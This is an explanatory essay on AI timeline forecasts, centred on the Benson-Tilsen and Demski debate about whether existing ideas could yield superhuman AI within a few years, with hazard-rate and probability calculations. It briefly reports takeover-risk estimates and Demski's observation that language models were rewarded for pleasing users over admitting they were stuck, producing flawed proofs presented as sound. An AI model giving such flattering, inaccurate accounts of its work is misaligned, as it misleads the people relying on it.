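# Are Confident Short AI Timelines Justified? Existing Ideas, Missing Theory and the Record of Past Breakthroughs

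## What does it mean to be confident that superhuman AI is a few years away?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The most debated milestone is superhuman AI, meaning AI that does almost all intellectual work better than the best humans. Some forecasters think it will more likely than not arrive within about five years, while others expect it to take decades. Funders, governments and researchers who work on the risks of AI would use their money and plan their careers quite differently in the two cases.

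One argument for an early date, the existing-ideas argument, starts from the ideas that AI researchers have already published. Researchers have tried few of these ideas together because turning an idea into working code takes so long. If AI tools could do that work cheaply and well, people using them could combine and test the known ideas in bulk, and might reach superhuman AI within a few years. Critics of this argument hold the missing-theory view, which is that superhuman AI needs several major ideas that nobody has yet, and that such ideas tend to take decades.

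In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated at length, with Demski arguing for short timelines and Benson-Tilsen against them. Benson-Tilsen wanted to know how anyone becomes *confident* that the date is near. They spent much of the exchange discovering that they meant different things by the milestone they were predicting and by being confident about it.

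### Which milestone?

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what is supposed to happen by then. "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is the most common name for the event, but also the one with the least settled meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for the survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, instead defines AGI as something that changes the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out and then using what it has learned to build powerful artefacts.

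A system that does nine-tenths of a physicist's daily work but has none of the ideas that win physicists prizes could pass the institute's test for that job. Benson-Tilsen would not count it as AGI, because the missing tenth is the part that matters. Conversely, a machine that had brilliant ideas but cost ten times a human salary to run would fail the institute's test and satisfy Benson-Tilsen's.

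The debaters also disagreed about how to use the word "AGI". Demski proposed using it for the fairly general chatbots of 2025, and using "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for "the really dangerous thing that can do almost anything better than humans can". Benson-Tilsen objected that half the argument was about whether those chatbots were generally intelligent, and suggested calling them "LP25", for the learning programs of 2025. Demski adopted LP25 and kept ASI. Looking at the same machines, a person using Demski's original vocabulary would have said that AGI had already arrived, while a person using Benson-Tilsen's would have said that it might be fifty years off. "Superhuman AI" in the sense given above is close to Demski's ASI.

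The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places the Automated Coder at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, roughly where a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human team in the world without AI. An older definition, in the group's *Takeoff Forecast*, required an AI that does the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The group's nearest equivalent to superhuman AI is a still later milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks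 and could automate all white-collar work.

Which of two people has the shorter timeline can depend on the milestone. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter reported a shorter timeline than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project for the Automated Coder but a longer one for TED-AI.

Forecasts often refer to two more events. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve their successors. Because it is a process, people may disagree about when it began even after it has happened. Full automation of work includes physical jobs, which need capable robots as well as capable software. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, warned in November 2026 that people also conflate the date when a system exists, the date when it affects the physical world, and the date after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These dates could be years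 apart.

### Dates as probabilities

A full timeline is a probability distribution over dates. Its median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, which need not be the most likely year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving soon. They later clarified in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, while their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because the distribution is skewed, since arrival cannot come earlier than today but could be decades away. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also expect computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in the further future, so the same amount of remaining work would take more calendar time, which extends the late side of the distribution.

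To compare forecasts that cover different spans, it helps to convert them into a hazard rate: the probability that the event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. Let the hazard be the same number *h* every year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the probability *P* that the event happens within *n* years is

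P = 1 − (1 − h)^n, which gives h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

For a 60% chance in five years, the fifth root of 0.4 is about 0.833, and the hazard is about 17% a year. Other forecasts convert in the same way:

| Forecast | Constant yearly hazard | Median wait at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 60% within 5 years | 16.7% | 3.8 years |
| 50% within 5 years | 12.9% | 5 years |
| 30% within 5 years | 6.9% | 9.7 years |
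| 15% within 5 years | 3.2% | 21 years |
| 5% within 10 years | 0.5% | 135 years |

A 30% chance of superhuman AI within five years is much closer to a 60% chance within five years than to a 5% chance within ten when they are compared by yearly hazard, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Going from 60% to 30% in five years divides the yearly hazard by about 2.4, and going from there to 5% in ten years divides it by another 13 or so. This is hard to see from the probabilities alone, since 30% looks about midway between 60% and nearly nothing.

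Few people believe the hazard is constant, and how it changes over time is part of their disagreement. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay gives a 3–10% chance of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45 years or so, with a median around 2075 and a long tail. Benson-Tilsen calls these "butt-numbers" and asks readers to treat them accordingly. The midpoints of those ranges imply a hazard of about 0.5% a year at first and about 1.3% later. The rise follows from the missing-theory view. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes to complete several steps in sequence when each step has a constant hazard. Nobody can finish the last step before the earlier ones, so the overall hazard is very low in the early years. Suppose three ideas must come one after another at equal rates, and the median wait for all three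 is 50 years. The chance of having all of them within ten years is then about 2%. With a single missing idea and the same median, it is 13%.

Demski's yearly probability, by contrast, drops sharply after about 2030. During the debate, Benson-Tilsen asked why it should, when one might as well "keep drawing 10% balls from the urn every year". (Five such draws give a 41% chance of at least one success.) Demski gave two reasons. First, fast-growing spending on computing clusters has driven much of the recent progress, and it cannot keep growing that fast past 2030 unless something extreme happens. Second, if the years of fastest growth pass without dramatic results, that is evidence that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI is based, was not enough.

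The logic of that second reason is sound, as an invented example shows. Two hypotheses are equally likely: either present methods suffice and superhuman AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, or they do not and the chance is 2%. The combined chance is 16% in the first year and 46% within five years. If superhuman AI has not arrived after five years, the first hypothesis becomes much less likely, and the combined chance for the next year falls to about 6%, even though the yearly chance is constant under each hypothesis. The decline is gradual, however, with no sudden drop at a particular year. Benson-Tilsen asked why the probability was not spread over worlds that need a little more work on algorithms, or a good deal more. Demski conceded that the evidence would shift opinion gradually and attributed the suddenness to the money.

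### High, narrow or well supported

In a forecast of superhuman AI, "confident" can mean that the probability of arrival within a few years is high, or that the distribution over arrival dates is narrow. A forecast can have either property without the other. Someone who is 90% sure that superhuman AI will arrive between 2060 and 2075 has a narrow distribution but not a short timeline. A timeline can also be short but uncertain, as when someone gives 60% to the next five years and spreads the other 40% across the following century.

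Two equal probabilities can also differ in how well they are supported, and so in how far they would move if something new came up. A 50% chance of heads rests on a great deal of knowledge about coins. Demski, by contrast, recalls giving 50% in 2016 to deep learning being the right approach to AGI because "I couldn't decide beyond a coinflip". Demski also said outright that Demski's own timeline for superintelligence was easily moved. The median wait was decades after conversations with Benson-Tilsen, and single-digit years after conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*.

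A forecast can also become better supported without its date changing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had hardly moved but that its members felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved. The extra confidence did not last, and within three months new evidence had moved Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

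In the debate, Benson-Tilsen objected to placing such a high probability on short timelines with such weak support. Benson-Tilsen first understood Demski to give around 50% to rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and later argued against a figure of 60% for AGI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen would have disagreed with 15% too, but found 60% anomalous because it means "more than a fair coinflip" within five years. Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that there is no strong evidence that people have all or most of them. Forecasters should therefore consider themselves fairly uninformed and spread their probability over a long period. Anyone who puts more than half of it into five years must know something that justifies doing so, and should be able to explain what it is.

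That last step is less secure than it looks, because the result depends on which quantity a person is uninformed about. Spreading probability evenly over calendar years gives little to the next five, but spreading it over the amount of computing power that superhuman AI might require gives a large share to the years when computing power grows fastest. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose argument Benson-Tilsen discusses in an earlier essay, reasons in the second way. Benson-Tilsen accepts the inference as valid but denies the premise that all the necessary inputs are growing, arguing that deep original thinkers about intelligence are in short supply. So ignorance alone doesn't justify the charge of overconfidence, which also requires the missing-theory view to be at least fairly plausible.

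Demski never claimed that the stated reasons should convince anyone. When he worked through the next few years, he found that an intelligence explosion before 2030 could happen only if one or two more big changes in training technique were enough, or if scaling alone got there before the money ran short. He lowered his estimate to "something like 30% as opposed to my earlier 50%". Benson-Tilsen still could not work out how anyone would reach 30%.

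Someone who gives superhuman AI by 2030 a 30% chance thinks it probably won't happen by then, which in ordinary speech is not a confident prediction that it will. Benson-Tilsen calls a probability confident when it is higher than the evidence offered for it supports, and in that sense even 30% can be too confident. The difference between Demski's and Benson-Tilsen's views is easier to see in hazard rates, meaning the chance that superhuman AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Demski lowered this estimate from roughly 13–17% to 7%, while Benson-Tilsen's essay implies between 0.2% and 1%.

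### What forecasters said in late 2026

The most aggressive published forecasts moved much earlier in the autumn of 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote on November 10 that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter, though not by as much, and put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

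The forecast with the strongest milestone and the shortest span comes from Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training chatbots on human ratings and is a former head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if development does not slow. People have quoted other numbers of his alongside this one, but those are chances of an AI takeover. He described the risk of a takeover within the year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he gave even odds of a takeover, with no date, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

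Patel also brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they disagreed mainly over the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the odds above 50%. Patel's summary puts Erdil's estimate at around 20%, though in the conversation Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, a slightly longer window. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so a forecaster can give a one-in-five chance of upheaval by the end of the decade and still expect full automation much later. Patel's own view, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is that superintelligence will come by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel describing the milestone as AIs "at least as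 good as the best human experts in every field".

These are the most outspoken people, and they are not a representative sample. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even most people who worry professionally about AI catastrophe think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its dates are much later, and easy to misquote because they are conditional. The institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance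 by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% around the later 2050s. This is approximate, because medians taken across different people do not strictly multiply. The panel also answered in April and May, before the METR report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had been the slowest of the expert groups over the previous 18 months.

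Converted to constant yearly hazards, with the two debaters added for comparison, the forecasts look like this:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Matching yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% |
| Christiano, to Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | 33% |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion past all human experts | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 28% |
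| Erdil, to Patel, November 2026 | The same | 10–20% within three years | 3.5–7% |
| Demski, end of the 2025 debate | Intelligence explosion | About 30% before 2030 | About 7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by majority of the panel | About 20% by 2039 | About 1.7% |
| Benson-Tilsen, before the debate | AGI, in the essay's sense | 3–10% in 10–15 years | 0.2–1% |

Erdil argued the sceptical side against Kokotajlo, yet the top of Erdil's range is about the same as the estimate Demski had reached in 2025 while arguing for short timelines. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their own probabilities were not hugely far apart.

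Different definitions do not explain the whole spread in forecasts. TED-AI must beat the top experts at virtually everything, whereas the institute's AGI need only beat the 90th-percentile professional at most of the job, so TED-AI should come later. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of that gap may come from the months between the two forecasts, and some from the wait for a panel to agree that AGI exists, but the gap is more than a decade, so much of it probably reflects real disagreement about how AI progress works.

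## How could existing ideas be enough to build superhuman AI within a few years?

Demski set out the existing-ideas argument in full only at the end of the 2025 debate, after he had cut his estimate to 30%. He asked Benson-Tilsen to imagine mid-2027, two years later, with AI models still improving at their 2025 pace. In this scenario, the models make up fewer facts and take in longer documents, and an experienced programmer or mathematician can hand them most routine work by describing it in plain English. None of this requires much creativity from the AI. Demski thought it would still "open the floodgates", because people could have AI search everything that researchers have published about intelligence, combine the ideas, and turn the combinations into working code with little effort.

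His reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. AI soon becomes reliable at finding, combining and implementing known ideas, even if it has hardly any new ones.
2. The cost of turning ideas into working systems has held AI research back.
3. The ideas already in print are enough for superhuman AI, or nearly enough, once people combine and test them.
4. Fast testing helps people find whatever is still missing.

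If all four are true, people could build superhuman AI within a few more years.

Demski took his example of slow implementation from cognitive architecture, the field of designing a whole mind from parts such as memory, perception and planning. A professor there may have a vision that takes several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If building it took a few weeks, people could try all the ideas that nobody has had time to try, and the faster results would make it easier to come up with new ones. Going from thirty years to three weeks is a speed-up of about 500 times. Demski meant this as an illustration, and it covers only the labour of writing the system. Training the system would still take just as much computing power.

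For the last step, Demski estimated that people with AI that implements ideas cheaply and correctly would have a 30% chance of creating "strongly superhuman" AI in a few more years. Slightly earlier, he had also given a 30% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2030, without assuming that such tools would arrive. The two estimates are only loosely consistent, since someone who is 80% sure of getting the tools and accepts 30% for what follows should give this route 24%.

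### Who does the research?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a more extreme version of the story, in which AI systems take over the research themselves. In co-author Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. The resulting intelligence explosion passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The AI Futures Project (2025) later modeled this process in three stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue), and then the intelligence explosion begins.

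Demski's closing argument requires only that AI automate coding. People still choose what to try, and he wrote that he was "not claiming the ingenuity comes from nowhere". His argument therefore depends less on AI's abilities than *AI 2027* does, and more on the published literature. If the known ideas fall well short, people with superb tools would still have to wait until someone thought of the rest, whereas in *AI 2027* the AIs doing the research could think of it. But Demski's scenario could still happen if AI never acquires good research taste, while the one in *AI 2027* would stall.

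He did borrow from *AI 2027* the point that language models do not have to improve at everything, and it had helped shorten his timeline. As long as the models keep getting better at the work that speeds up AI research, their other abilities can catch up later.

So far the research looks more like Demski's version. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic staff told METR's investigators that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone. METR also saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) says AI mainly assists because people still have better ideas and research taste.

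Forecasters have changed their minds about how much that kind of assistance helps. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. This was in large part because the group had come to expect less speed-up from AI that automates only some of the work, the stage Demski relies on. Eleven months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier again in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

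### Reliable without being creative

In mid-2025 Demski himself had doubts about whether AI could apply known ideas reliably. He could talk at length with a language model about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and find no fault in its explanations. But when he asked it to apply the theory to something slightly different from a textbook example, it made basic mistakes. Its proofs of new theorems usually assumed the conclusion, and in newer models this error was harder to spot but still there. He compared the models to students who have memorised the textbook but never done the exercises. He suspected their training was partly at fault, because it rewarded them for giving people what they asked for and not for admitting they were stuck.

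His mathematical examples are now out of date. By the autumn of 2026, Christiano and Wiblin were describing mathematics as a field that AI had already automated, and they expected AI to start automating AI research within a year or two.

Cole Wyeth, a sceptic commenting under the debate in 2025, argued that language models were very bad at getting things done over a long period. One had run a small vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would have. Wyeth said he would change his mind if AI could competently complete realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours, and would then put at least 75% on short timelines. Demski answered that companies had barely begun to train models for such work. He also said that he would lengthen his timeline significantly if the models still played games worse than a child at the end of 2025.

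The evidence from software has since moved a long way towards Demski's view. In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where SWE stands for software engineering. Easy verification matters because an AI that can check its own work can keep going by trial and error. This works well for software with many routine parts, but less well for programs that are heavy on algorithms or need a clever idea about their overall structure.

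Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objects that even the long software tasks overstate AI's abilities, because tests of AI favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier. Naam looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that, at OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

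This is a more serious objection to *AI 2027* than to Demski. A person who stays in charge can break a messy project into easily checked pieces and give those to AI, but AI that does the whole project has to handle the messy parts too. Demski's claim about reliable implementation has gained more support since he made it than his other three claims have.

### What follows from what people already know

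Reliably combining known ideas is of little use unless the combinations contain something new, and Demski argues that they contain a great deal. The argument starts from a remark by TJ, who attended a live discussion between the two debaters and described language models as a way of taking the deductive closure of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows logically from what people already know.

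The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows logically from them. Suppose one paper shows that a promising design for AI memory fails only because training becomes unstable, and a paper in another field shows how to prevent that kind of instability. The conclusion that the design would work with this fix is in the deductive closure of the two papers, even if nobody has read both. A language model is trained on a vast range of text and can reason step by step, so in principle it could draw very many such conclusions. Demski thought that an AI able to draw all of them would answer questions better than any human expert and might already be dangerous.

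Demski then raised the limit by adding induction, the step from particular cases to a general pattern. What he called the inductive closure starts with human knowledge and everything that can be deduced from it, adds every pattern those results support, and repeats the process with the larger set. As evidence that language models can take the inductive step, he cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. Models trained on a function's inputs and outputs, but never shown its definition, could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen was unconvinced, arguing that the models had merely attached a new name to concepts they already had and that the hard part of thinking is forming the concepts.

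Deduction is safer than induction, because valid deduction from true statements yields only true statements, while a pattern that fits all the data can still be false. The numbers 1, 2, 4 may continue with 8, if each is double the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. Anything deduced from the wrong pattern would be unreliable too. So AI could not work out an inductive closure just by thinking. Somebody would have to run experiments along the way to rule out false patterns, so the argument depends on fast testing as well as good reading.

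A commenter objected that even the deductive closure is far too powerful. The closure of the standard axioms of set theory contains every provable statement in mathematics, including the solution to every open problem that has one. A simple program that writes out all possible proofs in order would find all these statements if it could run forever. Demski agreed and said he should have limited the amount of computation.

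The number of possible combinations matters when researchers can run only a limited number of tests. Suppose superhuman AI requires combining a particular few of 1,000 published ideas in one system. Those ideas form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million sets of three and more than 8 trillion sets of five. Suppose also that researchers could once run 1,000 tests, enough to try each idea alone, and that AI lets them run a million on the same budget. A million tests would cover every pair but less than 1% of the sets of three. If researchers chose their tests blindly, running a thousand times as many would let them combine about one more idea than before.

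The search becomes far easier if each correct idea improves the system as soon as someone adds it. Researchers can then add ideas one at a time, keep whatever helps, and find the right five out of 1,000 in at most about 5,000 tests. So whether existing ideas can lead to superhuman AI within a few years depends heavily on whether partial solutions produce measurable gains.

Demski argued that AI capabilities are relatively easy to improve because "you can just try things and see if they work". Benson-Tilsen replied that researchers mostly try things in small, short training runs, so they find the improvements that show up in those runs. Evolution, by contrast, could select a genetic change whose benefit appeared only after a brain had been learning for twenty years. If some ingredients of general intelligence help only over long periods, small, short runs will tend to miss them.

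AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, works on problems where partial progress is easy to measure. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. A commenter raised AlphaEvolve as a counterexample to Benson-Tilsen, but Demski declined to use it. He wrote that language models obviously make brute-force search more efficient by concentrating on likely candidates, but that it was not clear how far this could go.

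Computing power may turn out to be a tighter limit than programming. Progress depends on some combination of research talent and computing power, and nobody knows whether it would fizzle out or "go vertical" if there were far more talent than computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander calls this one of the biggest blanks in his picture of the future. Demski's argument has the same gap. If a test takes little work to write but a lot of computing power to run, a thousand ideas that are ready for testing will have to wait in a queue.

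In the comments, Demski used a bridge analogy to describe the remaining disagreement. Benson-Tilsen had said that steel beams do not assemble themselves into a bridge, because somebody has to understand loads. Demski answered that he pictured an architect who throws in so many beams that the pile rises out of the water and people can drive across, with no guarantee of safety. He thought the important question was how adequate the existing ideas are. Benson-Tilsen replied that Demski's pile would collapse under the first truck, and that the real situation was closer to building a bridge without even an intuitive grasp of gravity.

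Demski believes it takes less understanding partly because of how he reads the history of AI. He thinks researchers have failed for more than fifty years to combine the insights of separate papers in one system, and that the choice of method has mattered less than how well people carry it out. He wrote that genetic algorithms, which breed programs by mutation and selection, do about as well as deep learning when given similar ingenuity and computing power. If so, many abandoned methods might work once somebody implemented them properly. He gave no figures to support this bold claim.

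### Two changes in training method

The best precedent for Demski's argument is how AI companies responded when building larger models was no longer enough. Early language models learned only to predict text that people had written. Demski reasoned that this method cannot exceed the level of that text, because a model that imitated human writing perfectly would write only as well as people do.

OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback when it trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. This raises the limit on the quality of the model's answers from what people can write to what they can recognise as good, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In practice the limit is lower, because the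 second model copies human judgement imperfectly and the people giving feedback often work in a hurry.

The first "reasoning models" came out in September 2024. Companies train them by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model tries each problem many times, writing out a long chain of reasoning each time, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Because no person has to judge the answers, the limit on the model's performance becomes what people can test, and they can test performance far above their own. Demski expected some of the skill to carry over to tasks without a checkable answer.

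These two changes persuaded Demski that the leading companies would abandon a method that had stopped producing improvements. They also give some support to the idea that useful inventions have already been published. Christiano and others had worked out how to train models on human feedback years before ChatGPT, but it took time and engineering for the idea to matter. Demski assumes that AI will shorten this kind of delay.

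The precedent also worried him because the two changes came 22 months apart. At that rate, there would be time for only one or two more before AI assistants made a large difference to research, so he concluded that either those changes or scaling alone would have to be enough. He thought scaling was less promising. If training runs became 568 times larger before July 2030 and nothing else changed, he would give superhuman AI no more than a 10% chance. So most of his 30% must come from new training methods and the research tools that help people find them.

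A single gap of 22 months is very little evidence about how often such changes happen. The next might take five years, or AI assistance might bring several in one year. How much each change contributes is also unclear, because better training methods and larger models arrived together.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a similar count in January 2026, when he said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" (Faster, Please!, *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, 2026). He suggested that these would involve continual learning, better memory, and longer or more efficient use of context. He has also dated AGI to 2030, give or take a year. The agreement with Demski is only rough, because Hassabis's breakthroughs may be bigger than Demski's changes in training method, and his AGI may be a lower bar than superhuman AI.

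Benson-Tilsen distrusts all such counts. In the comments he objected to people who say that AI "just needs" memory or continual learning. They may be right that these are missing, but failing to see any other obstacle is weak evidence that there is none, especially for someone who does not know how intelligence works.

### Fixing shortcomings one by one

In much of the debate, Benson-Tilsen named something that language models did badly and Demski suggested a fix. For example, Benson-Tilsen observed that models need far more text than a person does to learn the same thing. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a human learner gets. With small changes to the design and repeated passes over the same text, entrants had matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Demski argued that AI companies had not needed such tricks while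 they had plenty of data, and could adopt them when data ran short. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than the models of 2025. Demski thought this was unsurprising given the entrants' small budgets.

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended the live discussion, compared the exchange to whack-a-mole. People who worry about AI safety often make the same complaint about optimists, because answering every danger anyone has named gives no protection against one nobody has thought of. Bagiński argued that, by the same reasoning, Demski should expect language models to have shortcomings nobody has described yet, and that to be confident of superhuman AI soon, he would need to understand intelligence well enough to account for all of them in advance.

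Demski had two answers. One was that safety researchers cannot count on a second attempt, because the first uncaught flaw in a superintelligent system might kill everyone. Capability researchers can try another idea when one fails, which Demski called whack-a-mole "with infinite retries". His other answer was that people only need to fix the shortcomings that stop AI from speeding up AI research, and AI can then help with the rest.

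Bagiński replied in the comments that the shortcomings probably have a common cause, which he called a "latent generator". If so, researchers who fix the symptoms one at a time may never reach the cause, and new symptoms will keep appearing. He granted that repeated attempts might succeed anyway with unlimited time and resources. But the claim under discussion was a 60% chance of superhuman AI by 2030, and that deadline limits the number of attempts.

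Demski replied that the players get stronger with every mole they hit, because each improvement to AI also improves the tools for making the next one. How much this helps depends on how quickly the work speeds up. Suppose the first fix takes a year and each later fix takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten fixes then take about four and a half years, and the total stays under five years however many more are needed. If each fix takes only 5% less time, the limit is 20 years. With no speed-up, ten fixes take ten years and a hundred take a century. Bagiński still thought the process was rather unlikely to finish this way.

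Demski also pointed out that researchers can learn about the common cause by studying its symptoms. Safety researchers might not survive long enough to do this, but capability researchers can fix small problems and look for a pattern at the same time.

Bagiński has the stronger argument about timing. Unlimited retries make it likely that people will eventually succeed, which Benson-Tilsen never denied, but they don't make success likely by 2030. Demski's argument supports that date only if the shortcomings are few or each fix makes the next one much faster. Whether AI assistance speeds up research that much is an empirical question.

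### How quickly the probabilities fall

Even if each of Demski's four claims is likely, it may be unlikely that all four are true. The probability that they are all true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these probabilities is 80%, the chance that all four claims are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

| Probability of each claim, given the earlier ones | Probability of all four |
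|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 50% | 6% |

To reach 30% by this route alone, someone must assign each claim a probability of about 74%. Reaching the 60% that Benson-Tilsen criticized requires 88% for each, which is high for the claim that published ideas are nearly enough.

People who multiply these probabilities often get too low a result, because they judge each claim separately and forget that the claims tend to be true or false together. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, intelligence is fairly easy to build, and each of four claims independently has a 90% chance of being true. In the other, it is hard, and each has a 50% chance. Each claim's overall chance is 70%, and multiplying four of those gives 24%. Multiplying within each world first gives 66% and 6%, and averaging those gives the correct answer, 36%. It is higher because if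 one claim is true, we are more likely to be in the easy world, where the others are more likely to be true too.

Demski's last two claims are also connected in another way. If published ideas are fully sufficient, fast testing doesn't need to find anything more. Suppose there is a 15% chance that they are fully sufficient, a 35% chance that they are only nearly sufficient, and a 50% chance that testing supplies the rest if they are nearly sufficient. The total is 15% plus half of 35%, or about 33%. Multiplying the 50% chance that the ideas are at least nearly sufficient by the 50% chance that testing supplies the rest would give 25%.

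Superhuman AI could also come from scaling alone, or from AI doing its own research and finding ideas that people never had. Suppose that existing ideas have the 36% chance from the two-worlds example, scaling alone has 5%, and AI doing its own research has 15%. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 48%. But they are correlated, because a world where intelligence is easy to build favours all three. Correlation makes it more likely that several claims are all true, but less likely that one route works when the others fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is between 36% and 48%.

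Neither correction can make an argument likely to hold if it has one very unlikely premise, because the chance that all the premises are true is never higher than the chance that the least likely one is. Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI tools could speed up research somewhat. But he gave the work that OpenAI and similar companies were doing less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030, because he thought they were not working on the ideas that matter.

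## How much faster does AI research go when AI does the implementation?

A tool that writes code ten times faster does not make research ten times faster, because researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole program gains when one part of it speeds up, and it works equally well for a research project. If a share *f* of the time goes on one kind of work, and that work becomes *s* times faster while the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is

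1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose implementation, meaning writing code, debugging it and getting experiments to run, takes 60% of research time and becomes ten times faster. A 100-day project then takes 46 days, 6 for implementation and 40 for everything else, so research goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if implementation took no time, the other 40 days would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 2.5. With the same 60% share, the 500-fold speed-up in Demski's example would make research 2.49 times faster.

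| Implementation's share of the time | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |

Nobody outside the AI companies knows which row is right, and the companies' own figures allow a wide range. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Claude does at least large chunks under close direction on more than 90% of the work, including that 26%. Research could go at most 1.35 times faster if only the 26% sped up, and at most ten times faster if the whole 90% did.

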